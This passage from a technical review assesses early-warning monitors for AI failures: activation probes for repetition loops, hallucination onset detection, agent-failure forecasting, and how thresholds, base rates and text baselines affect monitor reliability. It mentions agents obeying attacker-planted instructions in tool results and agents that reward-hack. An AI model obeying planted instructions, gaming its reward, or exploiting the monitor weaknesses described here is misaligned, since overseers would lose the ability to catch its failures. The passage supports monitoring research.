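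Many of the new flags also came more than a thousand tokens before the onset. On Mistral, the adapted probe flagged about as many tokens far from the loop as just before it. If it had detected a sign that a loop was about to start, one would expect more flags just before the loop. It may instead have learned to recognise responses that are likely to go wrong at some point, which could still be useful but is a different kind of prediction.

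### Is the probe just measuring length?

On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually starts after the point where a normal response would typically have ended. A probe that detected only that a response was unusually long would therefore raise some alarms before the loop began. De Negri and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and it is the most important one for deciding whether the activations predict a loop.

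The evidence on this point is mixed. In sound responses, every probe flagged more tokens as the text got longer. On Apertus, long before the loop began, the adapted probes flagged a larger share of tokens in looping responses than at any of the first 2,048 positions in sound ones, which length alone can't easily explain. On Llama, the flagged share in long sound responses reached the same level as in looping ones, so length might explain many of the early flags.

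The study's length rule can't show how early length alone could warn of a loop, because it raises its alarm only at the last possible token. A better comparison would be a rule that raises an alarm at an earlier token, one that only 5% of sound responses reach. Its alarm would come before every loop that starts after that token, at the same false-alarm rate as the probe. The study doesn't include such a rule, so we don't know how much of the probe's early-warning rate of 0.66 on Apertus it would match.

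The other limitations are less serious. An alarm during a loop that later ends normally counts as a false alarm. De Negri and colleagues didn't test whether the probes can distinguish a harmful loop from repetition that the user asked for. They chose the training method using only repetition loops, so another kind of failure may need a different method.

### The drop on new kinds of prompts

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources of prompts, programming problems and medical questions, out of training. On these, the frozen probes' early-warning rates were 0.46 for Apertus, 0.20 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the onset for all three.

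This drop may exaggerate how much of the signal was lost. The thresholds came from the original sources, where they gave false alarms in about 5% of sound responses. On the new sources, the frozen probes gave false alarms in only about 0.3%, so they were in effect running at a much stricter setting. Their early-warning rates on the new sources are close to those on the original sources when false alarms were limited to 1%, which were 0.43, 0.18 and 0.08. Llama's loops also started much earlier on the new prompts, at a median of about token 330 instead of 1,140, which left less text in which an alarm could come before the loop. Setting new thresholds on the new sources would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds.

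The adapted probes did better on average, but their results varied widely. On Apertus, they gave an early warning for nearly all loops, though there were only 24. On Llama, the adapted probe at its best layer had an early-warning rate of 0.95 on programming problems and 0.02 on medical questions. On Mistral, the equivalent probe's rate averaged 0.73 over three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the outcome depended largely on the random start of training.

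### Agent failures measured from the end of the run

Timing is harder to judge for agents because most records show only whether a run succeeded. Huang and colleagues trained their PrefixGuard monitors on this information. For a horizon of three steps, they labelled the final step of every failed run and the three before it as positive, and all other steps as negative. For the longest horizon, they labelled every step of a failed run as positive.

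The monitor converts each step, including the action, tool and result, into word frequencies and uses these to sort the steps into a small set of learned event types. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each step, then estimates the risk of failure, and no part of the process uses activations.

Huang and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks: WebArena (using websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with written guidance) and TerminalBench (working at a command line). Recall in the table is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step. Lead is how much of the run remained after the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero.

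| Benchmark | Recall, next 3 steps | Lead, next 3 steps | Recall, rest of run | Lead, rest of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The false-alarm rates were between 7% and 12%, close to the 10% target. A longer horizon always gave more lead time. Compared with the three-step monitors, though, the monitors for the rest of the run had higher recall on WebArena and lower recall on the other three benchmarks.

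Recall by itself can be as misleading as AUROC. One comparison method, which scores how unusual the mix of actions in a run is, raised an alarm in every failed run on three of the four benchmarks. Its alarms had a lead of only 4% to 8% of the run, so it mostly detected runs that were about to end. PrefixGuard's much longer leads are a real advantage over this method.

But lead measured from the end of a run is weaker evidence of a warning than lead measured from the onset of the failure. In the unsolved phone case, the alarm came at step 13 and the run ended at step 20, a lead of seven steps, or 35% of the run. Suppose the first uncorrected error came at step 6. The alarm would then have come seven steps after the failure began. If the agent had kept trying until step 40, the lead would have grown to 27 steps, though the alarm came no earlier. Measuring from the end therefore makes a monitor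 look better when agents continue for a long time after a fatal error.

The labels make this worse for short horizons. If the error happens at step 6 and the run ends at step 20, a three-step monitor is trained to treat steps 6 to 16 as safe and only the last four as risky. It may then learn to recognise how failing runs end, for example with repeated repairs or a handover to a person, rather than what made them fail.

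To measure how far a warning precedes the onset of failure, researchers would need to locate the first uncorrected error in each of these runs. A language model could mark that error, as in Pan and colleagues' study, but even one step of uncertainty about its position matters when the lead is only two or three steps.

### How fast could a monitor react?

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) asks how soon a monitor can detect that a hallucination has begun. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Itkin treats the first token of each passage as a change point, meaning that measurements of the text follow one probability distribution before it and another afterwards. The 33 measurements for each token include text statistics and the probabilities the model gave to its own words, but not the model's activations.

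Each new token with measurements *x* provides evidence of log(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) that the change has happened. A standard method, CUSUM, adds up this evidence, resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. If *D* is the average evidence per token after the onset, and false alarms occur once every *γ* tokens on average, then the average delay of any monitor is at least about

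ln(*γ*)/*D*.

This bound becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. Itkin estimates *D* at 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different way of estimating *D* gives 1.6.

Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens is lenient, since the responses average about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 5% of sound responses, as in the study of repetition loops, would require a *γ* of about 2,400. The bound would then rise only to 2.2 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of *γ*.

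Real monitors were much slower. The fastest one, a recurrent network combined with CUSUM, caught only 24% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens for those it caught. If a miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the monitors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Marked passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so the model had often finished the false statement by the time the alarm came.

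About half of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens (somewhat more on a ratio scale) comes from the score. It captured only 0.78 units of evidence per token out of an estimated 3.5, which alone would give a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because successive scores are strongly correlated. Itkin tried adding measurements and changing the training objective, but neither reduced the delay.

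The bound of 1.3 tokens follows from the assumption that measurements have the same distribution right up to the onset, and so contain no advance sign of it. The bound therefore doesn't limit how early a warning can come. Under that assumption, an alarm before the onset can only be luck, and De Negri and colleagues note that Itkin's evaluation counts such an alarm as a miss. A study designed this way can estimate how much false text a user will see before the alarm, but it can't find a warning state even if one exists.

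Researchers could look for an early warning by comparing the measurements from the last few tokens before each hallucination with those from similar positions in accurate responses. If the two differed consistently, the assumption behind the bound would be wrong, and a monitor might be able to warn of a hallucination before the first false word.

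## How often is an alarm right when failures are rare?

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it raises them early. A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that precede or accompany a failure, depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent runs, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the warning state appears has a detection rate of 75% (60 of 80 failures), a false-alarm rate of about 15% (140 of 920 successes) and a precision of 30% (60 of 200 alarms).

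Suppose an operator moves this monitor to easier tasks, where only 8 runs in 1,000 fail. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the monitor catches 6 of the 8 failures and raises a false alarm in 151 of the 992 successful runs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are now right.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

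precision = *d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

Equivalently, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by *d*/*f*, which is about 4.9 for this monitor. When 8 runs in 1,000 fail, the odds against failure are 124 to 1, so *d*/*f* would have to be 124 for half of the alarms to be right. To reach that, even a monitor that caught every failure would need a false-alarm rate no higher than about 0.8%.

### What the repetition-loop alarms are worth

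De Negri and colleagues don't report precision for their frozen probes, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. The table uses the thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5% of sound responses.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of loops | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Looping responses with an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sound responses with an alarm | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
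| Alarms that are right | 37% | 61% | 64% |
| Alarms that are right and early | 24% | 36% | 17% |

Of 1,000 Apertus responses, 32 loop. All 32 raise an alarm, as do 54 of the 968 that don't loop, so 32 of 86 alarms are right. In 21 of the loops (66%), the alarm comes before the loop begins, so 24% of all alarms are both right and early. Excluding the 11 alarms that come after a loop has begun leaves 75, so the conditional failure probability for a response that has raised an alarm but isn't looping yet is 21 in 75, or 28%.

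Of the three models, Apertus has the lowest precision, mainly because it loops least often. Mistral has the highest precision but the smallest share of early alarms, so we can't tell from precision whether a monitor warns of loops in advance or only detects them once they have started.

A stricter threshold raises precision but gives fewer warnings. With the 1% limit, the Apertus probe gives about 13 early warnings and 14 false alarms per 1,000 responses, and 70% of its alarms are right. Raising the limit to 5% adds 8 early warnings and about 41 false alarms. Raising it again to 10% adds only 3 more early warnings but 49 more false alarms.

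On the programming and medical questions kept out of training, Apertus looped in only 0.2% of responses. The probe's false-alarm rate on sound responses also fell, from 5.6% to 0.3%, so its precision was about 40%, slightly higher than before. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 5.6%, there would have been 2 correct alarms and 56 false ones per 1,000 responses, a precision of about 3.5%.

That was partly luck. Shorter responses explain only a little of the fall, because the false-alarm rate of random alarms, which depends only on length, fell only from 5.0% to 3.7%. The rest must come from lower scores on the new questions, which nobody could have counted on. The 40% is also based on just 24 loops.

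A monitor whose alarms are almost always right on a test set with many failures can be mostly wrong when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that stop before a customer-service task is done without producing any error message. Their monitor measures how far a run's activations and text lie from those of successful runs, and checks for tool errors. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its alarms were right, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed. The researchers calculate that with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 25% of alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise these figures only to 38% and 10%.

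### Many chances to raise a false alarm

These calculations count each response or run once. A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a false-alarm rate per step can look deceptively low. If the rate is *p* at each of *n* independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. In the example with 80 failures in 1,000 runs, a monitor that catches every failure has a precision of 63% if 5% of successful runs raise an alarm. If the false alarm rate is instead 5% per step and each run has ten steps, about 369 successful runs raise an alarm and precision drops to 18%.

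Real steps are seldom independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without assuming independence, a 5% alarm rate per step could mean that anywhere from 5% to 50% of runs raise an alarm within ten steps. The share is 5% if the same runs raise the alarm at every step, and 50% if no run raises it more than once. An operator therefore can't work out from the per-step rate how many runs a monitor will interrupt, and has to count the runs that raise an alarm.

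When responses have hundreds of tokens, a random alarm can flag only a tiny share of them without raising false alarms in too many responses. De Negri and colleagues' random alarms flag about one token in 10,000, which is enough to raise a false alarm in 5% of sound responses. A probe can flag far more tokens at the same false-alarm rate because its flags are concentrated in a few responses.

One possible remedy is to require several flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64, lowering the threshold each time so that the 5% limit still held. Neither run length made alarms come earlier. For an adapted probe on Apertus, the early-warning rate fell from 0.70 when one flagged token was required to 0.67 when 64 were.

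In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) built a monitor for robots by training a probe on the activations of OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulated episodes that failed after the researchers blocked part of the camera's view, the probe distinguished the last steps before the failure from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

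They then set the threshold so that 5% of steps in episodes with a clear view would score above it. A warning required two such steps in a row, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Even so, the monitor started an average of 3.32 warnings per clear-view episode. Warnings covered only 2.6% of steps, but an episode has roughly 380 steps, so if warnings occurred at random, 96% of episodes would contain at least one.

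Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot also failed 43 of 100 episodes with a clear view in the main test. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so the rate on new episodes could be higher or lower. They also trained and tested the probe on episodes with the same tasks and starting positions, so the AUROC would probably be lower than 0.972 in new situations.

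### How an AUROC of 0.92 can go with no detections

Suppose 100 sound cases include 8 that score higher than every failing case, while the other 92 score lower than every failing case. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be above the scores of all the failing cases, so it detects none of them. A threshold that allows ten could detect them all. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but when the limit on false alarms is tight, detection depends on the few highest-scoring sound cases.

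Gao tested activation monitors in four settings, choosing each threshold on cases set aside for that purpose. For high-stakes messages and refusals, Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks, so only the other two tests were prospective. The table gives the main activation monitor in each setting.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the two limits |
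|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is about a high-stakes situation | 0.945 | 50% | 65% | 1.0% and 2.0% |
| Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | 0.934 | 72% | 78% | 1.8% and 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted by an attacker | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 0% and 18.7% |
| Whether an agent operating a website will fail | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | none |

The results for high-stakes messages are better than they look. The threshold had to be cautious because there were only 69 sound cases to base it on, and the monitor raised only a fifth of the false alarms it was allowed. Detecting half of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 1% could be quite useful.

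In the test with planted instructions, an agent reads a tool result in which an attacker has hidden a command, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will obey it. A second version of the monitor, which averages the activations over the whole text instead of reading only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.92. But at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, and at the 10% limit it detected 4.

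This monitor also raised no false alarms at either limit, so its thresholds were stricter than the test cases required. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as detected if any attempt in which the agent obeyed raises an alarm. The result therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack useful information, but anyone who had installed the monitor because of its AUROC would have had no protection at the 5% limit.

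For the main activation monitor, the 10% threshold failed in the opposite direction, with false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Two other monitors, which used visible information alone or together with activations, reached 20.0%. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would have only a 0.17% chance of occurring if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets of cases therefore probably differed in kind.

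The figures are also unstable. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts per case, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used. The test also fell two short of Gao's minimum of 40 obeyed instructions.

Training a monitor for the false-alarm limit it will operate under may help more than raising its AUROC. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained a monitor to rank cases well only where false alarms are below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. But a similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

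### How many sound cases a threshold needs

A threshold can satisfy a 5% limit on the data used to choose it and still exceed the limit on new cases. To certify a threshold with 95% confidence, Gao asks how likely the observed number of false alarms would be if the true rate were above the limit. If it were 5%, the chance that *m* independent sound cases would all stay quiet is 0.95^*m*. This falls to 5% or less when

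*m* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4,

so certification takes at least 59 sound cases. A 10% limit takes 29, and a 1% limit takes 299.

With only 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. More cases allow a lower-ranked score to be used. The refusal setting had 372 cases, and its certified 5% threshold was the 12th-highest score, so 11 cases (3%) scored above it.

The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten cases. The website setting had only 23 independent task templates with sound runs, which is too few even for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, and doesn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold on 21 successful runs. Two of those runs raised false alarms, a rate of about 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs failed, their calculated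 precision would be 25%, but the true precision could be as low as 10% or as high as 73%.

Having enough cases doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Huang and colleagues tested versions of their monitor that sort an agent's progress into a limited number of risk states. When they limited false alarms to 10% of successful runs, 25 of the 48 monitors they trained, including all 12 for websites, never raised an alarm on a test run. Successful runs had entered the riskiest state so often that even raising alarms only there would have exceeded the limit. The best monitor, on customer-service tasks, caught 84% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.8% of successful runs.

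### What risk control guarantees

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a general method called risk control to choose thresholds. Their monitor takes any score that estimates whether the output so far is sound, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. They run it on *n* sound sequences with known outcomes and count how many, *k*, would raise an alarm at any step. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

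(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may give at most four false alarms. The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen sequence. Because an alarm at any step counts against the whole sequence, the limit already covers the accumulation of false alarms over a run.

This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the sets of sequences that the researchers might have collected, but the threshold from any one set can still give a rate above the limit. A stronger version of the method guarantees, as Gao's does, that the chosen threshold meets the limit with a given confidence, such as 95%. With Gao's exact calculation, 99 sequences would then allow one false alarm instead of four. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs at least 19 sound sequences and the stronger one needs at least 59.

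Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the limits, and alarms on wrong mathematics solutions came about halfway through on average.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches, which depends on the score. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions when the score came from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, and about half when it came from Mistral's own token probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead limit the share of missed failures, but the number of false alarms then depends on the score.

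The guarantee also does not cover precision, because it does not account for the base rate of failures. Mistral got 74% of the problems wrong, so with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, about 90% of the alarms would be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% wrong, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only a quarter of the alarms on its solutions would be right.

Both versions assume that the sequences used to set the threshold are exchangeable with those the monitor will process later. Roughly, this means that if you shuffled the old and new sequences together, you couldn't tell from their contents which were which. New users, new tasks or an updated model can make this assumption false, and Gao's planted-instruction test shows how large the error can be.

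One response is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots, with scores between 0 and 1 and a target of false alarms in 10% of successful episodes. After each successful episode, the threshold rises by 0.045 if there was an alarm and falls by 0.005 if there wasn't. Nine successes without an alarm therefore offset one false alarm, which moves the false-alarm rate towards 10% even when conditions change. After *N* successful episodes, the overall rate can differ from the target by at most 21/*N*, or about 2 percentage points for 1,000 episodes.

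The bound applies only to the average over the whole period, so it can hold even if the method does badly for part of that time. In simulation, false alarms stayed near the target except when the lighting and the objects changed together. The method also requires someone to find out how every episode ended, which is easier for a robot moving a cup than for a chatbot giving medical advice.

### Compare precision with the base rate

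Apertus loops in only 3.2% of responses, so at 37% precision, a response that sets off an alarm is more than 11 times as likely to loop as one picked at random. In the hypothetical case with a base rate of 0.2% and an unchanged false-alarm rate, precision was only 3.5%, but that is about 17 times the base rate. Such an alarm would be a strong leading indicator, even though it would be wrong 28 times for every time it was right.

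High precision can likewise mean very little when most runs fail. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, 98% of alarms were right, but 87% of all runs failed, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have been right 87% of the time. The alarm multiplies the odds of failure by about 6, whether 87% or 1% of runs fail.

Whether a low-precision alarm justifies stopping a run depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much would be lost by stopping. Checking a run is often less disruptive than stopping it, and Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for review. If 10 of 1,000 runs failed, the monitor would raise about 105 alarms at its 10% false-alarm rate. A person who read those 105 runs would find about 6 of the 10 failures, while reading 105 runs chosen at random would turn up about one.

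## Does the internal state predict more than the task and the visible text do?

A monitor can rank runs usefully for review without detecting anything about how a run is going. If it gave a high score to every run on a hard task, a reviewer who checked the high-scoring runs would find more failures than by picking runs at random, but a list of the hard tasks would work as well. A person or a simple program may also be able to find signs of trouble in the text without access to the activations. Anyone who claims that an internal state is an early sign of failure therefore has to show that it predicts more than the task and the text do.

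### Predictions made before the answer begins

Ashok and May built a system in which a probe predicts the model's behavior only when it is confident, aiming for 90% accuracy. Otherwise, the model writes its answer as usual. The probe's predictions of whether the model would refuse or answer were right more than 90% of the time. It was confident for 83% of prompts in a mix of harmful and harmless requests, but for only 44% and 15% in two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. For failures to produce the required JSON, it was confident in a little over 8% of cases on two datasets and in none on a third. The probes also did somewhat worse on prompts that led to longer outputs.

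On 27 classification datasets, the system cut the computation needed to generate answers by 65% on average and lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy. But the results don't show that the activations predict more than the prompt's text does, because Ashok and May compared the probes only with chance. Harmful requests are usually recognizable from their wording, so a classifier that used only the prompt's text could probably predict many of the refusals too.

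Their probes were close to chance at predicting wrong multiple-choice answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, had more success with short-answer questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were wrong. If four of the ten are wrong, the target is 0.4, whereas the usual label, based on one greedy answer, would be 0 or 1. The probe also learns which prompt tokens to weight most heavily.

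Across three datasets and five models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for question length and 0.48 to 0.61 for the confidence the model stated before answering. A simpler probe that averaged the activations over the prompt reached only 0.56 to 0.70, so probe design may explain part of the contrast with Ashok and May.

All ten answers to a question share one prompt and therefore one score, so the probe can't predict which attempts will fail. It estimates how hard the question is for this model, which is enough to send hard questions to a stronger model, one of the uses Miftakhova and Zaytsev propose. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions would be a stronger comparison than question length, but the main results don't include one.

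### Predictions made while the model is writing

Reasoning models sometimes fail to reach an answer. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tried to predict this from activations early in the response. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and stopped each response at 10,000 tokens. In the run they probed, the model finished 62% of the problems and got 90.3% of those right, compared with 6.6% of those it didn't finish.

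At token 150, the best of 28 layers gave an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five test folds. Even this is probably too high, because the layer was chosen on the same data. Any AUROC below 0.5 was also replaced with its mirror image, so 0.45 became 0.55. An uninformative score would then average about 0.53 if this was done once for the whole sample, and about 0.58 if it was done in each fold.

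Over nine positions between tokens 50 and 300, the probe beat a baseline computed from the model's output (repeated phrases and uncertainty about the next token) by 0.035 on average, with a *p*-value of 0.063. That baseline leaves out the problem number. AIME problems get harder from 1 to 15, and the problem number has a correlation of 0.43 with whether the model finishes. Oladri and colleagues consider this weak because it explains less than 19% of the variation, but by the same measure an AUROC of 0.608 explains only about 3%. If the chance of finishing falls steadily from problem 1 to problem 15, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, which would make the problem number a better predictor than the activations.

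*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports much higher figures for Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that uses the language model's last-layer activations over the whole response and its attention weights. On competition mathematics, Gnosis distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 across the four models in the main comparison. It came close to its full accuracy after only 40% of the response, even though its training used only complete answers.

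The early result is hard to interpret. A reasoning model may state its answer well before the end, so the first 40% can already contain the mistake, and nobody knows where the 40% mark falls until the response is over. The test problems also come from three competitions of different difficulty, and there is no baseline that uses only the question. Gnosis beat judges that read only the text, including an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.90 to Gnosis's 0.95. But Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on each model's own mistakes, and those judges had no such training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the activations.

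### Does a coding agent's state predict anything beyond "no change"?

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two open models to solve programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro benchmarks. They ran the tests after every edit and trained probes to predict whether the current program passed them all. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2.

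They then trained separate probes to predict the test result a given number of steps later. For Laguna, using a different test set, the best layer gave these approximate AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Current program | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations represent programs it has yet to write. But the label changes only when the agent edits the program, and the median run has only two edits in 52 steps. The program may therefore be the same 25 steps later, in which case a probe that detects its current state will also appear to predict its later state.

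A persistence forecast predicts no change. Suppose that at 1,000 moments in these runs, 300 programs pass their tests and 700 fail. Twenty-five steps later, 270 of the 300 still pass, and 70 of the 700 have started to pass. The persistence forecast is right about 270 of the 340 programs that pass later (79%) and wrong about 30 of the 660 that fail later (5%), so it reaches an AUROC of 0.87 without any information about future edits.

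A probe detects the current state less reliably. Let *A* be its AUROC for the current program. Let *a* be the share of later-passing programs that already pass now, and *b* the share of later-failing programs that pass now. If the probe's score depends only on whether the current program passes, apart from noise, its AUROC for the later program is

0.5 + (*a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

In the example, *a* − *b* is about 0.75, so a probe with *A* = 0.77 would score 0.70 without any foresight. Persistence alone would reproduce the reported figures at 25 steps if *a* − *b* were 0.19 on Verified and 0.47 on Pro. It could easily explain the Verified result, but the Pro result would require stronger persistence. Silva and colleagues don't report a persistence forecast, but they have published the runs, so other researchers could calculate one.

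Their two controls don't establish whether the internal state predicts more than the task and the visible text do. When they trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, so the probes weren't finding patterns in noise. But shuffling also destroys the persistence of labels, so this control doesn't measure how much persistence contributes. They also kept all runs of each task together in either the training set or the test set, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from recognising easy ones.

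Even the result for the current program has a simpler possible explanation. Each task starts from a program that fails some of its tests, so the label is always "fails" until the agent makes an edit. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything yet would beat chance. This matters most for the forecasts. They leave out the last 50 steps of each run, and a run has at most 100 steps, so every forecast starts in the first 50.

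A fairer test would be to take only programs that fail now and predict which will pass 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues collected up to ten runs per task, so they could also compare runs of the same task.

### Why activations can't contain more than the full text

The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, so anyone with the text and the model's weights could compute them again. Gao states this formally. Let *O* be everything the model has received and written so far, *A* = *f*(*O*) the activations, and *Y* the later outcome. Then

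*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

which means that once *O* is known, *A* provides no further information about *Y*. Any rule *h*(*A*) for raising an alarm is also a rule *h*(*f*(*O*)) based on the text. The result requires *O* to be complete. If an observer can't see the system prompt or part of the reasoning, the activations may well contain information that the observer lacks.

Information within this ceiling can still be hard to extract. A 300-digit number determines its prime factors, but nobody can see them by looking at it. Similarly, a text classifier might need to be as large as the model to match a simple probe. Probes don't reach the ceiling either. On Natural Questions, one of Miftakhova and Zaytsev's datasets, the best probe for Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.815 before the answer and 0.773 after it, when more information was available.

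The ceiling affects how to interpret comparisons between probes and text classifiers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations from the first step of reasoning predict whether the answer will be correct with an AUROC of 0.787. It proposes subtracting the AUROC of a word-frequency classifier trained on the same step, and interpreting a positive difference as information that is in the activations but not in the text. Such a difference can show only that this classifier missed something. The classifier also gets only the text of the first step, while the activations depend on the question too, so the question's difficulty could account for the gap.

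A probe may still be the better tool because it requires so little computation. In Gao's measurements, saving one layer's activations caused no detectable delay for a single request and added 0.067% to the time for a batch of eight. The strongest text monitors in the same study needed forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter model.

### How probes compared with text monitors

In the four settings already described, Gao also trained a text monitor and a monitor that combined text with activations. The last two columns give the share of cases detected at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

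| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, activations | AUROC, both | Detected, text | Detected, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is about a high-stakes situation | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| Whether an agent operating a website will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

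The evidence that activations help is strongest for refusals. The text monitor already included the larger model's forecasts, but adding activations helped it catch more refusals with fewer false alarms. Some test requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that didn't, the combined monitor's detection rate was still 8.3 percentage points higher than the text monitor's (95% interval 4.9 to 11.7).

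For high-stakes messages, the 26-point gain was over a monitor based only on words, and a better text monitor might reduce it. In the two agent settings, the data don't show that activations add anything. A refusal may be largely settled by the time the model has processed the request, whereas an agent's success also depends on later random draws and on what its tools return.

Visible context can also improve a monitor based on activations. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studies agents that can score points without doing the task as intended. An agent with a high activation score for this tendency did not necessarily act on it at its next step. Adding the model's uncertainty and details of the decision it faced improved the predictions.

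### When the question explains both the state and the error

A hard question can both put the model in the warning state and cause the error. The state will then precede errors even if it carries no information about how this particular attempt is going. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and attempts both equally often. A warning score that depends only on the question, and is higher for the hard one, will rank a random correct attempt and a random wrong attempt in the right order 81% of the time, in the wrong order 1% of the time, and as tied 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.90 across both questions, but 0.5 among attempts at the same question, because all of those attempts get the same score.

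Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUROC = *λ* × AUROC(same question) + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC(different questions),

where *λ* is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong attempt, in which both attempts answer the same question. In the example *λ* is 0.18. Many studies collect only one attempt per question, which makes *λ* zero. Their AUROC then consists entirely of comparisons between different questions, so however high it is, it can't show by itself that the probe detects anything about the attempt.

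Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using 192,315 published responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each response by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The score uses neither the question nor the response, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes.

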